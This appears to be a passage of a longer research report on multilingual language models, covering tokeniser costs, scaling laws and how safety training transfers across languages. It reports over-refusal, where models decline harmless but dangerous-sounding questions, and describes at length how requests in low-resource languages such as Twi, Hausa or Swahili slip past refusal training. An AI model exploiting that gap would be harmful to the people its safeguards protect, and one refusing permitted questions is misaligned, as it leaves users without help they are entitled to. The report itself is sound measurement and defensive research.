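Script explains much of the difference, but not all. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet and still needs almost twice as many tokens as English, whichever tokeniser is used.

### The same passage in English, Hindi and Santali

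These ratios directly affect how much money, time and memory a task takes. Suppose a company uses GPT-5 to simplify the wording of a passage that is 1,000 tokens long in English, the new version is the same length, and the model writes 100 tokens a second. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI charged developers $1.25 per million tokens that GPT-5 read and $10 per million that it wrote.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026) estimates the usable window for a language by dividing the full window by the token ratio. The last row shows this estimate for a 128,000-token window.

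| | English | Hindi | Santali (Ol Chiki script) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the passage | 1,000 | 1,570 | 13,720 |
| Price of 1,000 rewrites | $11.25 | $17.66 | $154.35 |
| Time to write one | 10 seconds | 16 seconds | 2 minutes 17 seconds |
| Passages that fit in the window | 128 | 81 | 9 |

Developers who pay by the token see the extra cost on their bills. Someone using a chatbot in Santali would notice slower replies and a model that loses track of the conversation sooner. The gap would be smaller for an app that sends the same long English instructions with every request, because those instructions cost the same whatever the user's language. The test sentences are fairly formal, and everyday messages may give different ratios.

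At Sarvam's prices, the 1,000 Santali rewrites would cost about $1.45 on Sarvam-105B, assuming its paid service uses the tokeniser the company published. Most of the saving comes from a much lower price per token, though the tokeniser alone reduces the cost by a factor of 7.6. Arimbur and colleagues did not test which model writes better Santali.

### What newer tokenisers changed

Petrov and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023, when they found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites their work as one of the studies that established the field. Since 2023, developers have greatly reduced the gap for many widely spoken languages.

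OpenAI doubled its vocabulary from about 100,000 tokens to 200,000 between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Hindi went from needing 4.78 times as many tokens as English to 1.57 times as many, while Santali's ratio rose slightly. Meta enlarged its vocabulary from 128,000 tokens to about 200,000 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 and trained on far more multilingual text. By Somide's measure, Amharic and Tigrinya, which share the Ethiopic script, fell from 9.3 times the English figure to 3.2. Google's Gemma 4 has a still lower ratio for Amharic, at 2.5. Llama 4 and Gemma 4 both still need almost nine times as many tokens per word for N'Ko as for English.

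Vocabulary size is only part of the explanation. Alibaba's Qwen 3 has a smaller vocabulary than Gemma 4, but its N'Ko figure is lower, at about six. Sarvam-1, an older model than Sarvam-105B, has a vocabulary of only 68,000 tokens. It is very efficient in Marathi, but it needs over seven times as many tokens for Urdu as for English, and 17% more than GPT-4o for English. A developer who adds tokens for one script must either enlarge the vocabulary or leave fewer tokens for other scripts.

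The changes have also removed a reason to type Hindi in Latin letters, as many Indians do. With GPT-4's tokeniser, the Latin version of a Hindi text needed 40% as many tokens as the Devanagari version. The Latin version now needs 8% more tokens than the Devanagari with GPT-4o's tokeniser, and 23% more with Sarvam-105B's.

It is less clear whether extra tokens reduce a model's accuracy. *The Token Tax* (2025) argues that they do, because spreading a text over more tokens makes it harder for the model to learn how distant parts relate. Somide compared the token penalty of 15 African languages with GPT-4o's average scores on three tests and found almost no correlation (0.04). Amharic had by far the highest penalty but scored 59%, close to the middle of the group, while Wolof had a low penalty and the lowest score, 37%.

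With only 15 languages, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance. Somide's result therefore does not rule out a moderate effect, but it suggests that something else matters more. Somide attributes the gap to the amount of training text, though OpenAI has not published how much Wolof or Amharic text it used to train GPT-4o.

### Many languages in one model

A model stores what it learns in a fixed number of adjustable values, called parameters. If developers add languages without enlarging the model, its performance in each language may get worse because all the languages have to share the same parameters. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Cross-lingual transfer counteracts this effect, because training on one language, such as Spanish, can improve performance in another, such as Portuguese.

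In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) measured both effects in 774 training experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. To measure transfer, they trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language and recorded how well it predicted new text. They then trained a second model on an equal mix of that language and another, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the first language equally well. If the second model needs 84 billion tokens, it has read as much of the first language as the first model did, so the other language has made no difference. If it needs fewer, the other language has helped, and if it needs more, the other language has hindered it.

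They measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Related pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, helped each other. A shared script mattered even more than a shared language family, probably because the two languages can then use many of the same tokens. Across all pairs, however, how much one language helped another barely predicted whether the help was mutual. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner.

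This puts languages with unusual scripts at a further disadvantage. Santali has its own alphabet and no close relative with much text online, so it probably gains less from the rest of the training data than Catalan does.

### The ATLAS rule for adding languages

Longpre and colleagues summarise the effect of adding languages in a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data:

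error = E + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

Error measures how badly the model predicts text, and E is the part that no amount of training removes. K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens in each language. The other letters are constants the team estimated from its experiments.

The middle term is the error from having too small a model. The team put φ at 0.11, so going from one language to a hundred makes this term about 1.7 times as large. The last term is the error from having too little text. Because ψ is −0.04, the same change makes it about 17% smaller, which is the benefit of transfer. The curse is therefore fairly mild, and developers can offset it with a larger model.

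The formula also shows how much larger. To serve r times as many languages without making any of them worse, developers must multiply the number of parameters by r^(φ/α) and the total number of tokens by r^(1+ψ/β). The total amount of computing then grows by about r^0.97. Longpre and colleagues worked this out for four times as many languages, and the other two rows follow from the same exponents:

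| Languages | Parameters | Total tokens | Tokens per language | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 17% fewer | 2.0 times |
| 4 times | 1.4 times | 2.7 times | 32% fewer | 3.8 times |
| 10 times | 1.7 times | 5.3 times | 47% fewer | 9.3 times |

Transfer between languages reduces the text needed for each one, but the larger model offsets nearly all of that saving, so the compute required grows almost in proportion to the number of languages.

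The rule assumes that every language has enough text, which is unrealistic for most. Suppose a model learns 50 languages from 20 billion tokens each. Extending it to 200 languages would take about 13.7 billion tokens in each language. FineWeb2 has about 0.7 billion tokens of Amharic, counted with Gemma 4's tokeniser, so the model would have to train on all of it about 19 times.

Each repetition teaches the model less. Another part of ATLAS describes this for a language with U different tokens, when the model reads D tokens in total and D is larger than U:

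useful tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

The constant λ sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. However often the model trains on the same text, the useful amount never exceeds U × (1 + 1/λ). In the experiments, Hindi and Swahili already showed diminishing returns from repetition. The rule for adding languages leaves repetition out, so it probably understates how hard it is to add a language like Amharic.

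The exact multipliers may not hold for today's leading models, because those models are probably much larger than the ones in these experiments and commercial developers do not give every language an equal share of the training text. Prediction error is also only a rough guide to how useful a model is to a language's speakers.

### What money and scale can fix

The tokeniser is the easiest of the three causes to fix. Sarvam reduced Santali's token count from many times that of English to less than twice, and a developer with far more money could do the same. The obstacle is mostly timing and priorities. Developers choose the vocabulary before pretraining, and changing it later means retraining at least part of the model. Users' only option is to switch to another model. A better tokeniser makes a language cheaper and faster to use, but Wolof's poor scores suggest that it would not by itself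 make a model good at the language.

Making models larger largely solves the problem of languages sharing limited capacity. Companies keep building larger models for other reasons, and languages with enough text benefit. This may partly explain why the strongest models now do so well on translated exams.

Developers working on small languages also have good reason to build on these large models. Longpre and colleagues found that, for a model in one language, starting from an existing multilingual model works better when training on fewer than about 144 billion tokens. Training from scratch gave better results only after a point between 144 and 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. FineWeb2 has far fewer tokens than that, even for Hindi.

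Funding can also help recover existing text that never reaches a model. Speakers can check language labels, and libraries can scan books and newspapers. This could help Gujarati or Amharic a good deal, since both have long written traditions and tens of millions of speakers. Better labels need not be expensive, since *CommonLID* relied on volunteers and its organisers offered them co-authorship.

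When a language has little written text, developers can try to supplement it with machine-translated text. Zamir and colleagues improved their Chichewa and Māori models this way, so machine-translated text is not always harmful. But the method needs a translation system that already works reasonably well in the language. Without one, it would produce the kind of text that Wehr deleted from the Greenlandic Wikipedia.

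About three-quarters of FineWeb2's 1,868 language sets contain no more than 1,000 documents each. A larger model can apply what it learned in English to a question in one of these languages, but it can't learn words and idioms that appear nowhere in its training data. Someone has to write them down or record them first, which takes the speakers' time and consent.

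## How alignment training carries over from English

Developers appear to do most alignment training in English. Much of it carries over to other widely written languages, because models seem to use much the same internal process to refuse harmful requests in all of them. It carries over poorly to languages such as Hausa and Twi, at least in the small models that researchers can inspect. Training in more languages and adjusting selected parts of a model both help, but the gains vary widely between languages.

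### Which languages the training material is in

Alignment training uses example answers, preference ratings and written principles. Developers often use the ratings to train a reward model, a program that scores new replies so that people don't have to rate each one. They may also have the language model criticise and revise its own answers using the principles.

AI companies disclose little about which languages they use in alignment training. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) looked at the top-ranked models on Arena, where users vote on chatbots' answers. Of the 24 with a published technical report, 20 supported many languages, but only five reports described safety training and testing in several languages. Other companies may have done such work without reporting it, and practice may have changed since 2025.

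Meta's report on Llama 3 is detailed, but it gives the results of deliberate attempts to draw out harmful answers in only eight languages, six of them high-resource. Yong and colleagues note that other developers then adapted the model to languages outside those eight, such as Indonesian.

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a review in which 113 of 144 public safety datasets were entirely in English. Companies also have private data, so this count does not show what they train on.

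Safety research is also skewed toward English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers that mentioned safety, published from 2020 to 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops, and discarded 28% as irrelevant. In 2020, six papers dealt only with English and one covered other languages. In 2024, the figures were 118 and 35. The gap in the number of papers widened, as Yong and colleagues say, but the share that covered other languages rose from a seventh to almost a quarter. Chinese came second to English, with about a tenth as many papers. Half of the English-only papers did not name the language studied.

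Training material in English can also miss harms that depend on local usage. In South-East Asia, for example, "banana" can be an insult for an Asian person seen as having adopted Western values. Yong and colleagues suggest that linguists, anthropologists and AI researchers work together to write principles for particular cultures, and that native speakers check the resulting training data. A model can apply principles written in English to answers in Hindi, so what the principles cover may matter more than the language they are in.

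### Why English training often helps

Krasnodębska and colleagues tested how far English training carries over. They started with copies of Llama 3.1 that no longer refused most harmful requests, so any later refusals would come mainly from the new training. They then trained these copies on 2,889 English examples, each containing a harmful request, a preferred refusal and a rejected harmful answer. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one.

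In the version with 8 billion parameters, training on the English examples cut the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 59% to 2.5% across 12 European languages. In Latvian the share fell to 6.2%, slightly below the 8.1% after training on the same number of Latvian examples.

Part of this improvement came with a drawback. After the English training, the small model replied in the user's language much less often, with a drop of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal counts as safe, but it is less useful to someone who wrote in Slovak.

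Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, offer an explanation for why refusals carry over. A model processes a prompt in successive stages, called layers. At each layer its internal state is a list of thousands of numbers. Researchers record these states for many harmful and harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average state on harmful prompts − average state on harmless prompts

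If a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (4, 6) for harmful prompts and (1, 2) for harmless ones, the refusal direction would be (3, 4).

Wang and colleagues translated the same English prompts into 13 other languages and found that the refusal directions were nearly parallel. They then added the English direction to models' internal states while the models processed harmful requests in other languages. This made the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 stop complying with harmful requests in most languages, but in Yoruba its compliance fell only from 58% to 28%. Directions taken from German and Thai had similar effects, so the models seem to use one refusal mechanism across these languages.

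A shared mechanism helps only if harmful requests trigger it. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produced less distinct internal states in other languages than in English, and they see this as a key reason for failures in those languages. Their figures only partly fit that explanation. Llama 3.1 refused far less reliably in Yoruba than in German, yet its internal states were more distinct in Yoruba, with a score of 0.32 compared with 0.22 in German.

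Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to languages with extremely little data.

### Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

In August 2026, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues tested four such languages and reached a much less optimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They used machine translation to put Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a model should decline, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected these literal translations, then rewrote each one as people in their community might put it. The resulting collection, LoDNA, pairs each literal translation with its rewritten version.

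Some of the rewrites are slight. In a Swahili request for help opening a fake bank account, the literal version uses *bandia* for "fake" and the localised version uses *feki*, a borrowing from English.

Oppong and colleagues ran the prompts through Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, in versions with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and calculated the English refusal direction. For each African language they calculated the same kind of difference between harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured how much of the English direction this difference contained:

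retained component = (English direction · other language's difference) ÷ (English direction · English direction) × 100%

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in two lists and adding up the results. In the earlier example, the English direction is (3, 4). If the difference in Twi is (1, 0.5), the top of the fraction is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 5 and the bottom is 3 × 3 + 4 × 4 = 25, so Twi retains 20%. If the difference in Twi were (4, −3), it would be as long as the English direction but at right angles to it, so Twi would retain 0%. A negative result means that harmful prompts move the model's state away from refusal.

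For the literal Twi prompts in Qwen2.5, the real figures were 20.04 ÷ 233.81, or 8.6%. The table gives the retained component for literal prompts in each model:

| Language | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% | 5.8% | 8.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% | −1.6% | 1.0% |
| Amharic | 2.1% | −7.4% | −1.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% | 27.3% | −1.1% |

Swahili in Llama is the clear exception. Its difference and that of Twi in Qwen2.5 were both about 60% as long as the English direction, but Swahili retained more because its difference pointed closer to the English direction. Swahili did no better than the other languages in Mistral or Qwen2.5, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

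Localising the prompts changed little. The retained component fell from 8.6% to 6.6% for Twi in Qwen2.5 and rose from 27.3% to 27.7% for Swahili in Llama. Most of the loss therefore came with the change of language, before any cultural rewording.

Oppong and colleagues suggest that the models grasp the harmful request but fail to connect it to refusal. Their evidence that the models understood the requests is weak. Qwen2.5 mistook one Twi question for Wolof, another West African language, and answered in French. They present one of Mistral's Swahili replies as proof that the model understood a harmful request, but the native speaker who reviewed that reply noted only limited understanding. They also acknowledge that the tokeniser probably distorts the measurements by splitting Amharic into so many pieces.

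Wang and colleagues used translations of the same harmless prompts in every language, but Oppong and colleagues took their harmless Twi text from a set of English–Twi translations and their Hausa and Swahili text from a collection for training chatbots. The measured differences may therefore also partly reflect the kind of text, which could raise or lower the retained component.

### How far the findings conflict

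The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wang and colleagues claim that languages share a refusal direction when a model already refuses reliably in them, and their results for Yoruba were weaker. Oppong and colleagues studied languages in which small models have had little or no safety training. A model can have a shared refusal mechanism that harmful requests in Hausa seldom trigger.

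Wang and colleagues could show cause and effect because they changed the models' internal states and observed the effect on the answers. Oppong and colleagues instead measured how similar the states were, mainly at one layer, and describe their evidence as correlational.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the method of Wang and colleagues in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Adding the English refusal direction cut the share of harmful requests the model complied with from about 24% to 1% in Belarusian, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. Directions taken from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusals, even in those two languages. Ivanova concludes that the universality of the refusal direction is a matter of degree.

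Ivanova's measurements also show that comparing languages at a single layer can mislead. At the layer where the English direction worked best, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, so the retained component there would be near zero. But the Bashkir signal was most similar to the English one several layers later, and the Tajik signal several layers earlier. Some of the low scores for Hausa or Amharic could also come from measuring at the wrong layer. Still, the Bashkir and Tajik results support the view that English safety training reaches some languages only weakly. Ivanova checked the translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi, without native knowledge of the three languages studied, and trusted the Bashkir translations least.

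Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared direction works regardless of how much data a language has, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their other lower-resource examples were Polish and Thai, which have far more text and tools than Bashkir or Twi. A better test would use matched prompts in all these languages, compare every layer, and then alter the models' internal states to see whether refusals change too.

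None of these experiments covers the strongest models. Outside researchers cannot examine the internal states of Claude, GPT or Gemini, because the companies do not release the models' parameters. Those models are probably much larger than the ones tested and have trained on more text in most languages, so harmful requests in Swahili may trigger refusal more reliably. We therefore cannot use the 8.6% for Twi to estimate what a frontier model retains. The figure is more relevant to developers who build on small open models, which cost less to run.

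Size can help, but it does not guarantee that safety training carries over. Krasnodębska and colleagues tested two sizes of Llama 3.1 on requests in Slovenian. As released by Meta, the 70-billion-parameter model gave harmful answers to 7.4% of the requests, compared with 33.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also took copies of both models that no longer refused requests and retrained them using only English safety examples. After that retraining, the larger model gave harmful answers in Slovenian 19.8% of the time, compared with 2.1% for the smaller one.

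### Training in the target language

Adding examples in the other languages nearly closed that gap in the larger model. Krasnodębska and colleagues made the same number of examples in each of 12 languages and compared several mixtures. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer. The researchers count the "six others" (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian) as low-resource, though all have far more text than Twi.

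| Model and test languages | Before retraining | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, six high-resource | 67.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 70 billion, six others | 68.7 | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| 70 billion, Slovenian | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| 8 billion, six others | 59.0 | 3.3 | 6.0 |

The 12-language mixture had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so quantity may explain some of the gain. The languages seem to have mattered too, because the larger model still gave harmful answers to 5.2% of requests in the other six languages after training on a mixture that had six times as many examples as the English set but covered only the six high-resource languages.

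The smaller model did better in those six languages after English-only training, but it tended to switch to English, which makes that result less attractive. Scores on Global-MMLU hardly changed for either model. But the safety scores count only harmful answers, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Filtering training data can make up for having less of it. A project on Hindi used a large model to translate preference data, preserving computer code, formulas and web addresses, and then filtered out poor translations. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that 40,000 filtered examples worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. In another project, developers trained open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Ambiguous refusals in borderline cases made some of the models up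 to 16.6 percentage points less safe, and filtering them out reduced the damage.

Preference training can also reduce harmful answers a lot on one test and much less on another. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), it reduced Llama 3.1's harmful answers in Swahili from 48.6% to 18.2% on one set of requests. On MultiJail, a set translated by hand, the rate barely changed, from 37.8% to 37.1%. In Bengali, the rate fell substantially on both sets.

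### Adjusting a small part of the model

Some researchers try to save data and computing power by changing only the parts of a model that matter most for safety. Miao and colleagues looked for connections between layers that were active when a model refused harmful requests but not when it answered harmless ones. Some of these connections were the same in English and the other languages. They then retrained the model through these connections, using English as the reference and updating under 1% of the parameters. In Gemma 2, the share of harmful answers on MultiJail fell from 20.3% to 4.1% in Bengali and from 14.6% to 2.9% in Swahili.

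*Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) recommends a different method, which changes about 3% of a model's parameters. The results come from *Soteria*, an earlier experiment by Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025). They set simple tasks in 12 languages, such as naming a country's capital, and measured which attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens, contributed most to correct answers. They then adjusted those heads to make harmful answers less likely. An 8-billion-parameter model has about 1,024 heads, and half of them together have roughly 268 million adjustable output values, or about 3% of the model's parameters.

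The results were uneven. These are the percentages of harmful answers before and after the team adjusted the same heads for all languages. XThreatBench is the team's own set of harmful requests.

| Model and test | Language | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | English | 43 | 26 |
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | Tamil | 52 | 22 |
| Llama 3.1, MultiJail | Bengali | 34 | 32 |
| Mistral, MultiJail | Bengali | 20 | 2 |
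| Phi-3.5, XThreatBench | Telugu | 12 | 18 |
| Phi-3.5, XThreatBench | Thai | 5 | 16 |

The 2026 summary says the method improved safety in every language tested, but Microsoft's small Phi-3.5 model became less safe in several. The text of the *Soteria* paper also says that the rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages was often over 60% before the change, but its table shows no rate above 52% for those languages. The models kept their general abilities when the team adjusted heads separately for each language, with scores on the English MMLU exam falling by no more than 0.1 points.

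Code-mixing, the use of more than one language in a request, may need its own safety remedy. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee describe a method that detects when code-mixing has drawn a model's attention away from the words that signal danger, and redirects it to them. The method recovered about 80% of the safety lost to code-mixing.

Any of these fixes may need repeating as a model changes. Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee report that factual corrections made in English often fail to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada. Lemofouet and colleagues warn that teaching a model a new language can weaken its earlier safety training, so developers who add a language such as Chichewa to an existing model need to test its refusals again in both the new language and the old ones.

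## How safe and how useful the answers are in each language

In 2023 and 2024, several research teams found that models' safeguards were weaker in low-resource languages than in English. Newer tests show the same pattern in some companies' models and the reverse in others. Some models, but not all, also answer harmless but sensitive-sounding questions less helpfully outside English. Most of this evidence comes from small or older models, and very little covers languages with almost no text online.

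### A larger test of the old finding

In early work, the team that built the MultiJail test set got harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) cites this as one of several similar results. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026) tests newer models on the same set.

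MultiJail has 315 requests, each in ten languages: English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models from five companies, most of them at several settings that control how much the answers vary between attempts, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, giving 1.9 million answers, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each one was safe.

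| Model family | Harmful answers, safest configuration | Harmful answers, least safe configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| GPT | 4.2% | 6.6% |
| Gemini | 3.5% | 11.8% |
| Grok | 5.3% | 28.1% |

These rates combine all ten languages. Many of the models are small, fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, and none is among the strongest on sale in late 2026.

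GPT models often gave harmful answers most frequently in Swahili or Javanese, consistent with the older studies. Grok showed the opposite pattern, giving harmful answers to 22.0% of English requests and 12.3% of Bengali ones. In the Grok configurations that do not reason before answering, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok's high rates in English made it the least safe language in the test overall.

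The choice of judge changes these rates by a few percentage points. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged a sample of the same answers, the rate for GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. The small differences between the Claude, DeepSeek and GPT families are therefore uncertain, but Grok's rates are high whichever model judges the answers.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A high rate of harmful answers in Swahili could mean that the model is unsafe in general, that it is worse in Swahili, or that the Swahili requests happen to be hard ones. Zhang and colleagues separated these causes with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to tell a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions:

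P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

P(safe) is the probability of a safe answer. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, using σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). The other terms are:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this model is in this language |
| β | How hard it is to answer this request safely in English |
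| γ | How much harder the language makes all requests, for all models |
| τ | How much harder the language makes this particular request |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

English is the baseline, so δ, γ and τ are zero in English.

The average model in the test had a θ of 0.92. If it gets an English request with a β of −1 and an α of 1, the bracket comes to 0.92 + 1 = 1.92, and the probability of a safe answer is 0.87. If another language adds 0.5 of difficulty, the bracket falls to 1.42 and the probability to 0.81, so the share of harmful answers rises from 13% to 19%. A model with the same θ and a δ of 0.5 in that language would still have a 0.87 probability of answering safely.

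The Grok configurations without reasoning had an average θ of −0.36. They would answer the same English request safely with a probability of 0.65, so in this example switching models matters more than switching languages.

The average α in the test was higher, at 2.72. At that value, the extra 0.5 of difficulty would raise the share of harmful answers from 0.5% to 2.1%. A company could fairly describe this as an increase of less than two percentage points, and a critic as a fourfold increase.

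The formula also predicted answers well in an unfamiliar language. When Zhang and colleagues hid all the results for one language, the formula gave a safe answer a higher probability than a harmful one about 88% of the time.

The division between γ and τ is less certain. If all the Swahili requests are harder, the difficulty could come from the language as a whole or from each request separately. To settle this, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that τ was close to zero for them. In simulated data resembling their own, 2.5% to 27% of the requests picked this way were unsuitable, depending on how many requests the language really affected.

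With that caution, 44% of the other requests were harder to answer safely in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the general difficulty of the language. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps tended to be largest for physical matters such as theft and weapons, and were smaller for discrimination.

Bad translation explains some extreme cases but little of the overall pattern. Native speakers checked 945 translated requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems in 11%. Six severe mistranslations were among the requests with the largest gaps. Across all the requests, translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ. The native speakers also looked at 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme gaps and judged that 12 either mentioned something foreign to the culture, such as an American institution,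 or sounded less threatening in the other language.

### Why some models were least safe in English

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave harmful answers most often in English: all 16 for Grok, all four for DeepSeek and two of the five for Claude. Many of these are the same model at different settings. Counted once each, six of the 16 models gave harmful answers most often in English. DeepSeek gave harmful answers only about 3% of the time, so its higher rate in English involves few answers.

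Zhang and colleagues do not know why this happens, but they tested some possible explanations. One is that a model might seem safe in Bengali because it fails to understand the request. They had another model check Grok's answers for signs of misunderstanding and found them in only 2.2%. Correcting for these answers changed the rates by less than one point, and English remained 6 to 9 points worse than each low-resource language.

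A model could also understand a Bengali request but give an answer too vague to help anyone do harm, and GPT-5.2 would mark that answer as safe. Zhang and colleagues found evidence against this explanation when they read 300 pairs of requests and answers from the configurations that were least safe in English. Typically, the model gave a detailed harmful answer in English and a short refusal in the low-resource language.

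Another possibility is that the requests work best in English because people wrote them in English. Zhang and colleagues also tested XSafety, a second set that used Google Translate where MultiJail used human translators. Again 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53. Those 22 included eight more GPT configurations and eight fewer Grok ones than with MultiJail, so the reversal is not limited to Grok or to MultiJail. But both sets rely on translation, so a better test would use requests that native speakers wrote in their own languages.

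The remaining explanation is that companies train their models differently. Grok's developer may have put more weight on helpfulness, and that training may have had its strongest effect in English. Zhang and colleagues suggest that differing aims could explain the pattern, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless, so some of the refusals that count as safe are over-refusals.

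### What safety training costs on harmless questions

Safety training can make a model refuse a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program, or answer so cautiously that it leaves out the useful part. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter asked whether this affects speakers of some languages more than others. They compared four open models with versions of the same models that lacked safety training.

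Both versions answered 300 harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and in translations into five other languages. GPT-5-mini then judged which answer was more helpful. Yoon and colleagues define the Safety Cost in a language L as follows:

Safety Cost(L) = probability that the judge prefers the version without safety training

extra cost(L) = Safety Cost(L) − Safety Cost(English)

At 50%, the judge favours neither version overall. The table shows averages across the three sets of questions, and the last row gives the average extra loss in the five non-English languages.

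| Language | Gemma 3 | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.5% | 28.4% | 50.1% | 57.4% |
| Chinese | 33.6% | 34.0% | 44.1% | 55.6% |
| Vietnamese | 37.6% | 40.0% | 51.9% | 47.0% |
| Arabic | 36.9% | 41.4% | 54.7% | 44.1% |
| Korean | 37.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 43.8% |
| Thai | 38.6% | 40.9% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
| Average extra cost | +19.3 points | +10.9 points | +0.6 points | −10.3 points |

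Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who use other languages "consistently" lose more than English speakers. That is true of Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, but Llama 3.3 shows almost no difference on average, and with Qwen3 English speakers lose the most.

The word "cost" is also a little misleading, because the averages for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are all below 50%, which means the judge preferred the safety-trained version on balance in every language. Korean speakers still gained from safety training, though less than English speakers did. One reason for the overall preference may be that the Gemma version without safety training was slightly worse in general, scoring 2.5 to 4.8 points lower on ordinary tests. On the hardest of the three sets, there was a small net loss in some languages, with a cost of 54% in Vietnamese and 53% in Arabic, compared with 24% in English.

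Refusals accounted for most of the differences in lost usefulness on that hardest set, but for little of them on the other two. When both versions answered, the judge most often chose an answer because it had more practical steps and examples or covered more of the subject, which a developer who counts only refusals would miss.

### The "double penalty"

Yoon and colleagues say that most of the non-English languages face a "double penalty" of weaker protection and a higher cost than English. They measured protection as the number of percentage points by which safety training lowered the rate of harmful answers on MultiJail.

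The safety-trained version of Llama 3.3 gave harmful answers to 15.2% of requests in Arabic and 7.9% in English. Safety training lowered the rate by 18.4 points in Arabic and 22.5 in English, and its negative effect on answers to harmless questions was 4.6 points larger in Arabic.

Elsewhere the evidence for a double penalty is weaker. By the published rates, nine of the 20 combinations of model and non-English language show a double penalty. Four of the nine are in Gemma 3, where protection was at most 2.2 points weaker than in English, or about seven requests out of 315. Another is Qwen2.5 in Thai, although it gave fewer harmful answers in Thai (3.2%) than in English (6.7%). It counts as less protected only because the version without safety training also gave fewer harmful answers in Thai.

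Qwen3 falls outside the group because its cost is lower outside English. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to safety training that fails to take effect in other languages. The Korean results fit that explanation, since Qwen3 gave harmful answers to 10.2% of requests in Korean and 6.7% in English. But the rate in Thai was the same as in English, and in Chinese it was only 3.5%.

### How well the Safety Cost results hold up

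To check whether something other than safety training could explain the differences, Yoon and colleagues gave the models 300 ordinary instructions that do not sound dangerous. The average difference fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5, so most of it appears only with sensitive-sounding questions.

Answer length explained some of the rest. Among answers of similar length, the extra loss was 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5. Translating the answers back into English before judging them hardly changed the results. Native speakers of English, Korean and Chinese judged about a hundred pairs each, and agreed with GPT-5-mini 88% to 93% of the time when both picked a winner.

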